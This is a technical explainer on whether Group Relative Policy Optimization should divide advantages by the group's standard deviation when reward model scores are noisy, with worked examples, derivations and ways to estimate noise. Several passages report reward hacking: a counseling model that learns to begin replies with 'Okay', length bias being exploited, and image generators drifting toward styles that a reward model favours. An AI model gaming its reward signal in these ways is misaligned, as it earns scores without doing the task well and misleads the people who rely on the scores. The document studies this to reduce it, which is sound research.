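# Dividing group advantages by their standard deviation when reward model scores are noisy

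## How a group of scores becomes a training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for improving a language model after its initial training. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and a second model or a program scores them. GRPO then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. In its standard form, it also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This division needs the most thought when the scores come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, because those scores contain error, and in some groups the differences between them may be entirely error. Anyone setting up such a run has to decide whether to keep the division, drop it or replace it.

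### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning calls the model under training the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. GRPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which all update the weights in roughly this way:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

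The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely, and the number $A$ in front of it is the advantage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each update sums the contributions of all the responses in a batch, so a response with an advantage of 1.2 counts three times as much as an otherwise similar one with 0.4.

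The simplest choice for $A$ is the score itself, and on average it works. It is a wasteful choice, though. Suppose every score lies between 100 and 101. Each sampled response then gets a strong push upward, good or bad, and only the slight differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score removes most of this variance. Any baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves the expected update as it was, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

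$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

GRPO uses the group's mean score as its baseline. That mean includes the response's own score, so the condition does not strictly hold, but the only effect is to shrink the expected update by a constant factor. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which compares several ways of estimating advantages, therefore describes the version that only subtracts the mean as proportional to an unbiased estimate. It classifies the version that also divides by the standard deviation as biased. The proof above for subtraction has no equivalent for division, so division needs a different justification.

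### Scores from a reward model

People find it hard to grade a response on an absolute scale and easier to say which of two they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and fitted a reward function to their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the idea to text. Its labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.

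Both used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a real-valued score $r(x, y)$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is chosen in about 73% of comparisons, and if they differ by 3, in about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo rating system used in chess.

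These scores have no natural zero. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$ does not change the loss either. A response that scores 2 on one prompt may therefore be worse than one that scores −1 on another. The InstructGPT paper set the zero by convention, shifting all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0, but a single shift cannot remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

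The unit of the scores is partly a convention. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, so the data do determine a scale. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model and shows that it requires logistic noise with a scale parameter of exactly 1. With a parameter of 2, all the scores would double and fit the same comparisons equally well. In practice, the spread of the scores also depends on how long the designers trained the reward model and how strongly they regularized it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) treats the scores as arbitrary up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one may multiply them by any positive number and add any constant, and warns against comparing score margins between reward models.

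Practitioners have long rescaled rewards. Christiano and colleagues normalized theirs to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) set the standard deviation to 0.05, a value found by trial and error, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. It normalized over the whole buffer of annotated clips, so all rewards were divided by the same number.

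Reward model scores contain errors, partly because the human labels limit what any reward model can learn. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from taste and some from carelessness, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. A reward model can also err systematically. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write clinical counseling replies against a reward model alone. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The reward model score kept rising over the 200 steps, while the score on an external counseling benchmark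 fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37.

### Scores from a verifier

A verifier reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running unit tests on a program, and it is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Both its zero point and its unit have a fixed meaning across prompts. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the current standard, with preference models still valuable for open-ended work that no program can check. The two kinds of reward often pass through the same code. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from GRPO both for instruction following, with a learned reward model, and for competition mathematics, with 0/1 rewards.

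In a group of eight responses with 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0 if all eight are right or all are wrong, and at least 0.33 otherwise. Reward model scores are real numbers that seldom tie exactly but can be arbitrarily close together, so the divisor can be very small without being 0.

### The GRPO advantage

Call the responses sampled for one prompt a group, and let $G$ be their number and $r_1, \dots, r_G$ their scores. GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

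$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Subtracting the mean provides the baseline. It also cancels the offset $c(x)$, which all the scores in a group share, so it suits a reward model trained on pairs.

Dividing by the within-group standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the scale of the scores. If someone swaps the reward model for another whose scores are three times as large but otherwise the same, the advantages do not change, so the learning rate does not need retuning for the new scale. The subtraction and division together are called group normalization. Unlike the Atari work, which used a single divisor, group normalization computes a new divisor for every group from only $G$ scores.

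The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. When all the scores in a group are equal, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, so each advantage would be 0/0 without $\epsilon$. With it, every advantage is 0 and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. *AgentMath* (2025), which writes the constant as $\delta$, gives numerical stability as its purpose, and ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* sets it to 0.000001 by default. A constant of that size matters only when the scores are exactly or almost exactly tied. At a standard deviation of 0.02, it lowers the advantages by one part in 20,000.

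### From the advantage to the loss

The advantages then enter an objective, which the training program maximizes (or whose negative it minimizes as a loss):

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}}_{\text{average over tokens}} \Big\{ \min\big[\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,A_i\big] \;-\; \underbrace{\beta\, D_{i,t}}_{\text{KL penalty}} \Big\}$$

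Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Every token in a response has the same advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, so it starts at 1 and changes as training updates the weights.

The clip limits that movement. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token's term stops growing and contributes no further gradient once the token is 20% more likely than it was at sampling. The clip does not change the advantage itself. If the program makes only one update per sampled batch, every ratio equals 1 at that update and the clip has no effect, so an advantage larger than the scores justify affects the weights in full.

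The KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates the divergence for each token as $D = q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is zero where the two probabilities are equal and positive elsewhere, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that the penalty is used because a learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text. They drop the penalty for rule-based verifiers, which don't have this limitation. They also identify two sources of bias in the objective: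 averaging over tokens and dividing by the standard deviation.

### Where the formula came from

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual method for this kind of training, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns during the run to predict future reward. GRPO uses the mean score of the group instead. The original experiments sampled 64 responses per question from the policy, with a KL weight of 0.04 and one update per sampled batch, and raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt had a precedent in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which normalized an image generator's rewards with a per-prompt mean and standard deviation that it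 updated throughout the run.

The original GRPO runs used a learned reward model, although GRPO is now closely associated with verifiers. *DeepSeekMath* argues that scoring relative to the group suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, repeats the argument. This is a sound reason to subtract the mean, but it gives less support for dividing by the standard deviation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1 means the same thing on every prompt, and dividing each group by its own spread discards that meaning. *DeepSeekMath* also noted that existing methods relied fully on the reward signal, and it listed algorithms robust to noisy rewards as future work.

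Researchers have since differed on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents the formula with the division as the original and calls the version without it widely used. Baldo and colleagues, who train on reward model scores, leave the division out.

### One group worked through

Suppose a reward model gives four responses to the same prompt scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 1.118.

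| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. Some programs divide by $G - 1$ instead, which here gives a standard deviation of 1.291 and advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, in the same proportions as before.

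For this group the advantages look reasonable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response would beat the last in about 95% of comparisons, so training that pushes the policy hard toward the first and away from the last is probably pushing in the right direction. Suppose the same reward model scores the four responses to the next prompt 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. The best of these would beat the worst in only 51.5% of comparisons. What advantages does the same advantage formula give these responses, and should they move the policy as far as the first four did?

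## How the division enlarges noise

The second group gets the same advantages as the first. Its mean is 0.5, its scores lie 0.03 and 0.01 on either side of that mean, and its standard deviation is about 0.0224.

| First prompt: score | Score minus mean | Second prompt: score | Score minus mean | Advantage on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
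| 0 | −0.5 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

Neighbouring scores differ by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.02 on the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of comparisons when the gap is 1, but in only 50.5% when it is 0.02. Yet dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages equally large in both groups, so both push the policy equally hard.

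The second set of scores is the first set multiplied by 0.02, with 0.49 added. Group normalization cancels both changes, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* This makes reward models easy to swap, since the scale of their scores doesn't matter, but it also means that within a single run, prompts with large score gaps and prompts with tiny ones get advantages on the same scale.

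### Why every group gets the same total

Write $d_i$ for a score minus its group mean and $V$ for the group's variance, which is the average of the $d_i^2$. Each advantage is $d_i/\sqrt{V}$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{V} = \frac{G\,V}{V} = G$$

The squared advantages sum to the group size $G$ in every group whose scores are not all equal, or to $G-1$ if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $G-1$. With the first formula, the sum is 8 for a mix of eight excellent and terrible answers, and also for eight answers whose scores differ only in the third decimal.

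*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that inspect very large images, derives the same identity and gives a case where it matters. Twelve answers are all correct, but one receives a small penalty, for example for an additional zoom. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32 and the other eleven get +0.30, whatever the size of the penalty. In a group where half the answers are wrong and no answer has this penalty, a wrong answer gets only −1, so a trivial penalty can lower an answer's advantage more than being wrong does.

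The constant $\epsilon$ in the divisor does not prevent this. Even setting it to 0.0001, a hundred times ModelScope's default, lowers the largest advantage in the second group above only from 1.342 to 1.336. To halve the advantages, $\epsilon$ would have to equal the group's standard deviation, 0.0224.

Right-or-wrong rewards limit the effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, calculate that in groups of eight with 0/1 rewards, the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups that are not unanimous. They train models to recommend films, books and music, and one reward they consider is the fraction of human respondents who named the same title. If one response in a group hits a title that 1 of 40 people named, and the other seven hit nothing, its advantage is about 2.6, the same as if all 40 people had named the title. One run with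 this fractional reward diverged after about 850 steps. Training with the same reward was stable with a length control and on a different model, so they treat the forty-fold enlargement as a worst case. Reward model scores have no fixed smallest step like 1/40, so the enlargement has no comparable limit.

### One positive number per group

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the centered scores in a group by the same positive number, $1/\sqrt{V}$, which is 0.89 for the first group above and 44.7 for the second. Because the multiplier is positive, it cannot change which response scores higher. If the order within a group is wrong, the error comes from the reward model, and mean-only centering would push the policy in the same wrong direction.

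Before any clipping takes effect, dividing a group's advantages by their standard deviation changes the length of the group's contribution to the policy gradient but not its direction. The optimizer then sums the contributions of all the prompts in the batch, and the division changes the direction of that sum because it gives some prompts more weight and others less. The harm comes from this reweighting, which gives a prompt whose scores are mostly error as much weight in the update as a prompt whose scores are mostly right.

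Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the resulting advantages illusory in *Pref-GRPO*, a paper on training image generators. They write the gradient with a factor $1/\sqrt{V}$ in front and conclude that its size is proportional to that factor. This conclusion is easy to misread, because the centered scores behind the factor shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{V}$ and cancel it. A group with a tiny spread therefore counts the same as the other groups, although its score differences are far smaller.

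### How much of a score difference is real

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li and colleagues describe a reward model score with a simple noise model:

$$r_i = f_i + n_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the true quality of response $i$, expressed in the units of the reward model, and $n_i$ is the score noise, with variance $\tau^2$. Suppose for now that the noise averages zero and is independent of quality and from one response to the next. Let $s^2$ be the variance of true quality among the responses that the policy gives to this prompt. The variance of the scores in one group then has three parts:

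$$V = \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (n_i - \bar n)^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{G}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(n_i - \bar n)}_{\text{zero on average}}$$

On average, the quality part is $s^2(G-1)/G$ and the noise part is $\tau^2(G-1)/G$. The common factor cancels, and the fraction of the score variance that comes from real differences is

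$$\text{signal share} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}$$

The squared advantages sum to $G$, so about $G$ times the signal share comes from quality and the rest from noise. The split varies from one small group to another. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the formula gives the exact average split, provided one assigns half of the third term to quality and half to noise.

In the extreme case, all responses to a prompt are equally good. Then $s = 0$ and the signal share is zero, so the advantages are all noise, but their squares still sum to $G$. Subtracting only the mean also keeps this noise, but at the size it had in the scores.

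Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Their training runs with a learned reward model mostly improved without the division.

### Two prompts in one batch

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.3$ on two prompts. The policy's responses differ widely in quality on prompt A ($s = 1$) and are nearly equal on prompt B ($s = 0.1$). The signal share is $1/1.09$, or 92%, on prompt A and $0.01/0.10$, or 10%, on prompt B. A group of eight responses to prompt B typically has a standard deviation of about 0.3, the same as the noise alone. Such a group is near-tied, meaning that its score spread is no larger than the score noise.

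The table splits the average squared advantage of a response into its two sources. For mean-only centering, it omits the factor $(G-1)/G$, which applies to every entry.

| | Group normalization: signal | Group normalization: noise | Mean-only centering: signal | Mean-only centering: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.917 | 0.083 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Prompt B | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
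| Both | 1.017 | 0.983 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| Signal as part of total | 51% | | 85% | |

With group normalization, prompt B supplies half of the total squared advantage and more than nine tenths of the noise. With mean-only centering, it supplies 8% of the total squared advantage. A lower learning rate would not fix the problem with group normalization, because it would shrink the signal and the noise together and leave the 51% unchanged.

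The same calculation works for any number of prompts. Group normalization gives the plain average of their signal shares, while mean-only centering weights each share by the prompt's score variance. When the noise is equally strong for every prompt, prompts with more variance also have larger signal shares, so the weighted average is always at least as high as the plain one. The gap grows as the batch contains more near-tied groups.

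The result depends on that condition, because a wide spread is evidence of real differences only if the noise does not widen along with it. Suppose prompt B still has the same small quality differences, but the reward model's noise on it is 2 instead of 0.3. Its scores now vary more than those on prompt A, and nearly all of the variation is error. Group normalization gives a signal of 46% over the two prompts, while mean-only centering gives only 20% because it does not scale down prompt B's noisy scores.

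### Random error in groups of two

The effect of random noise is clearest in the smallest possible group, which has two responses. Each score lies half the gap between them from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the gap is 5 or 0.005. Vojnovic and Yun note that only the sign of the difference affects the advantages, as do Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

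Suppose the better of two responses is truly better by 0.02, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42. The better response scores higher in 51.9% of cases and lower in 48.1%. Vojnovic and Yun show that its expected advantage equals the difference between these two probabilities, which here is about 0.04.

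So each update treats the pair as a clear win for one side, but the average over many such pairs is roughly in proportion to the gap of 0.02. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on training with noisy rewards, states the general rule that normalizing the expected rewards is not the same as taking the expectation of the normalized rewards. In the example, normalizing the true scores gives 1, while averaging the normalized noisy scores gives 0.04, so the noise lowers the expected advantage.

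The same thing happens in larger groups through the divisor. Vojnovic and Yun find that, in the limit of very large groups, the expected advantage is the difference in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the observed reward, which includes the noise. A response whose quality is one standard deviation $s$ above average has an expected advantage of $0.1/\sqrt{0.10}$, or 0.32, on prompt B and 0.96 on prompt A. Both would be 1 if the reward model made no errors. Group normalization therefore allows for random noise to some extent, but less than mean-only centering, which gives 0.1 and 1.

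The remaining problem is variance. In the two-response example, the advantage has an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of almost 1, so it takes about 700 independent pairs for the accumulated signal to match the typical accumulated noise. Mean-only centering would need about 450, so on a single prompt the division only modestly worsens the signal-to-noise ratio. It does more harm to the other prompts in the batch, because the amplified noise is added to their useful contributions. If a pair on another prompt has a true gap of 1, the noise from the near-tied pair is about as large as the other pair's expected advantage under group normalization, and about 42% as large under mean-only centering.

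A reward model's error counts as random here if it varies from response to response in a way unrelated to any trait the policy could learn to produce. Such error averages out over many different responses. Scoring the same response again would not average it out, because a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time.

### A lower bound on the gradient error

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of why reinforcement learning fails for agents that act over several turns, prove that the noise puts a floor under the error of the gradient. In the notation used here, their result for one prompt is

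$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V_x}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient computed from $G$ responses, $g$ is its expected value, and $h$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability. $V_x$ is the variance of the observed scores over all the responses that the policy might give to the prompt. The proof separates each normalized advantage into a quality part and a noise part, $n/\sqrt{V_x}$. The noise part adds an error of its own, which averaging over $G$ responses reduces by a factor of $G$ and which nothing else can cancel.

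For a fixed amount of noise, the floor is inversely proportional to the score variance. The floor, $\tau^2/V_x$, is 0.083 on prompt A and 0.90 on prompt B, almost eleven times as much. Without the division, the same steps give a floor of $\tau^2$, which is 0.09 on both prompts.

The floor has a limit because the observed variance includes the noise, $V_x = s^2 + \tau^2$. The ratio $\tau^2/V_x$ is therefore one minus the signal share, and it approaches 1 as the real differences vanish. Under these assumptions, the floor for near-tied groups approaches that of a group made of pure noise, so the small variance in the denominator does not make the gradient error explode.

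A second theorem in *RAGEN-2* bounds the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{V_x}/\tau$. Because $V_x$ is never smaller than $\tau^2$, this bound is never below $\sqrt{G}$, so it cannot show by itself that noise dominates. Noise that averages zero adds nothing to the expected gradient, so a small change to the proof replaces $\sqrt{V_x}$ with $s$ and tightens the bound. For groups of eight, the bound is then 9.4 on prompt A and 0.94 on prompt B. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

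These results hold under conditions that real runs meet only in part:

- The noise has an average of zero for every response, and the same variance for all responses to a prompt.
- The policy samples the responses independently.
- The formula uses the exact mean and variance for the prompt, where GRPO estimates both from the same $G$ scores.

The last point matters because the group's standard deviation depends on each response's own reward. *Cord* (2026), a paper on another kind of language model, explains that the division can bias the gradient because of this dependence. The bound applies to noise from any source, including chance events in an agent's environment, and does not measure how much a learned reward model errs.

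Even noise that averages to zero moves the policy. *RAGEN-2* models updates with no useful direction as a random walk, in which the expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Four times as many steps therefore move the weights about twice as far, on average, with no benefit. The paper's remedy is to leave low-variance prompts out of the update.

### Errors that point the same way every time

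Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would almost never produce the group 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. Even if the four responses were equally good, their scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.26, and fewer than one group in a thousand would have one as small as this group's 0.022. When scores are this close, the random part of the error must be small on that prompt. The remaining differences are either real but slight or come from a bias that the reward model applies to all responses.

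Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 for every extra 100 tokens. Four equally good responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens then get scores 0.02 apart, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the longest an advantage of 1.34. If the next prompt also has equally good responses of these lengths, the longest gets 1.34 again. Its average advantage over many such prompts does not approach zero, because the error favors longer responses each time.

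Pairs of responses allow a direct comparison with random noise. Suppose that in each of 10,000 pairs, the two responses are equally good but the reward model scores the longer one 0.02 higher.

- If each score also contains random noise of 0.3, the longer responses collect a total advantage of about 380, against a typical random fluctuation of 100.
- If there is no random noise, every longer response gets +1, and the total is 10,000.
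- With mean-only centering and no random noise, each longer response gets +0.01, for a total of 100.

With mean-only centering, a pair with a true gap of 1 gets advantages of ±0.5, fifty times as large as the push toward length. Group normalization makes the two pushes equal. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore more dangerous when a reward model with a slight preference is very consistent than when its scores have more scatter.

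*Pref-GRPO* reports the effects of such preferences on trained image generators. Training with the reward model HPSv2 drifted toward over-saturated pictures, and training with UnifiedReward drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. In both cases visually similar images had received tightly clustered scores, and in the UnifiedReward run the scores kept rising as the pictures darkened. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the drift to the division, but their experiments do not isolate its effect, because their alternative replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons and still divides by the standard deviation. They also argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only slow the drift, since the preference would remain in the scores.

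Evidence from text supports that last argument, because the counseling model that learned to open its replies with "Okay" was trained without the division. A policy can exploit a fixed preference of its reward model with or without the division. The division increases the weight of that preference on prompts where the responses otherwise differ little.

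## Telling a near-tied group from an informative one

The more near-tied groups a run has, the more harm the division does. Before training begins, anyone choosing a scale can check how common these groups are by sampling a group of responses from the starting policy for each of a few hundred training prompts, then comparing the spread of scores within each group with the noise in the scores.

### Reading a gap as a preference

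The first step is to convert gaps in reward score into preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.02 means 50.5%. For gaps up to about 0.5, each 0.1 raises the probability by roughly 2.5 percentage points from 50%.

A whole group can be read the same way once its standard deviation has become a typical gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use the fact that the variance of the scores is half the mean squared gap between two independently drawn responses. For $G$ logged scores and the population formula, this gives

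$$\text{typical gap} = \text{standard deviation} \times \sqrt{\frac{2G}{G-1}}$$

In the group with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the typical gap between two responses is 1.83, which corresponds to an 86% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. In the group with scores from 0.47 to 0.53, the typical gap is 0.037, and that chance is 50.9%.

These percentages are accurate only if the reward model is well calibrated. You can check this by sorting held-out human comparisons by score gap and counting how often people chose the higher-scoring response. If they did so in 60% of the pairs with a gap near 1, the scores are about 2.5 times too far apart, because the formula assigns 60% to a gap of 0.405. Dividing all the scores by 2.5 corrects the percentages. A single factor isn't enough if the reward model is overconfident on only some kinds of prompt. The pairs should also come from the policy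 that is about to be trained, because the reward model's accuracy can be much higher on other models' responses.

The formula doesn't apply to a language model that grades responses on a fixed scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a checklist written for each prompt, an overall grade and automatic checks into a reward between 0 and 1. A response with full marks and one with none differ by 1, which the formula would convert to a preference of only 73%. Such a scale needs its own table showing how often people choose the higher-scored response at each gap.

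Even a calibrated reward model can score two responses 0.02 apart either because people would be indifferent between them or because the model can't distinguish them. The gap also doesn't show whether a second reward model, trained the same way, would rank them in the same order.

### Estimating the score noise

One way to find out is to train that second reward model on the same data with a different random seed. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten such models, with scores on a scale of 1 to 20, and compared them on four sets of prompts. The variance of a single response's score across the ten models was large on all four sets. Much of it came from some models scoring everything higher than others. Subtracting the group mean removes these offsets, so the variance to use is that of the difference between two responses'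 scores. If the two responses' errors are independent, this is twice the noise variance $\tau^2$ of one response, which gives the last column below.

| Prompts | Mean variance of one score | Mean variance of a score difference | Implied noise $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.09 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

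On the reasoning prompts, estimating the noise from the raw variance would give 2.17, which is ten times too high. The noise also differs fivefold between kinds of prompt, so a single estimate for a mixed training set will be wrong for most of the prompts.

On a run's own groups, two reward models are enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between their scores for response $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these differences in the group. Then

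$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2$$

The average of this quantity over many groups estimates the noise variance of one model's scores. With more than two models, the estimate should be averaged over all pairs. The models' scores should first be put on a common scale, for example by matching their average within-group spread. Otherwise, a difference in scale will look like noise.

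Changing the seed reveals only errors caused by randomness in training. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) also varies the data. For each model, it gives every human comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the estimate also reflects which comparisons the labelers happened to make. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that needs less compute. It attaches ten scoring layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, to one partly trained two-billion-parameter network. All ten scores share any error in that network, so the estimate doesn't include it.

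Full retraining has a milder form of the same weakness, because the copies usually start from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) picked the best of several responses with one reward model and rescored it with others. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overestimated the chosen response, and models from different pretraining runs agreed much less on how to rank responses. An error estimate based on retraining with different seeds is therefore a lower limit.

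Disagreement between seeds also doesn't reliably show which response is worse. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compared the disagreement between two seeds with the score of a third model that stood in for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses built to provoke disagreement. This result is a reason not to subtract the disagreement from the reward, but it doesn't count against using the disagreement to measure noise.

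For a language-model judge that samples its verdicts, the easiest way to estimate noise is to score the same responses again and use the two rounds of scores in the formula above in place of the two models' scores. Weng and colleagues rescored 16 fixed responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. A response's advantage changed sign between rounds 18.6% of the time, or 11.8% once the reward included automatic checks. They had kept only prompts whose responses differed in how many explicit constraints they met, so the rate in near-tied groups is probably higher. Rescoring misses every error that the judge repeats, so it gives an uninformative noise estimate of zero for a reward model that scores without sampling.

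Rewording the responses does work with a deterministic reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to the inputs of an existing benchmark, including one in which a language model must paraphrase the text while keeping its style and exact meaning. The scores of the paraphrased responses can again serve as the second set in the formula, and if paraphrasing makes every response slightly worse by the same amount, the shift cancels. However, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) cautions that the transformations that imitate everyday noise may not fully preserve meaning. When meaning changes, some of the measured change in score can reflect a real change in quality, which makes the noise estimate too high.

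A paraphrase of a long response is usually long as well, so comparing their scores usually won't reveal a reward model's bias toward length. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *STAR-GRPO*, which scores each response in two ways and uses the discrepancy as a sign of unreliability. If an error adds the same amount to both scores, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test based on the discrepancy alone sum to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

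### Close pairs and known ties

Errors of that kind show up only when something outside the reward model determines the right answer. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 102 prompts that have several equally valid answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model's result on the subset depends on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

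The 21 leading models in their ranking scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best benchmark average, scored 81.2, and two smaller models from the same series scored about 67.5. Judges given explicit criteria have since scored higher. Weng and colleagues report that a Qwen3.5 model scored 88.6 when it gave an overall grade and 97.3 when it also worked through a checklist for the prompt.

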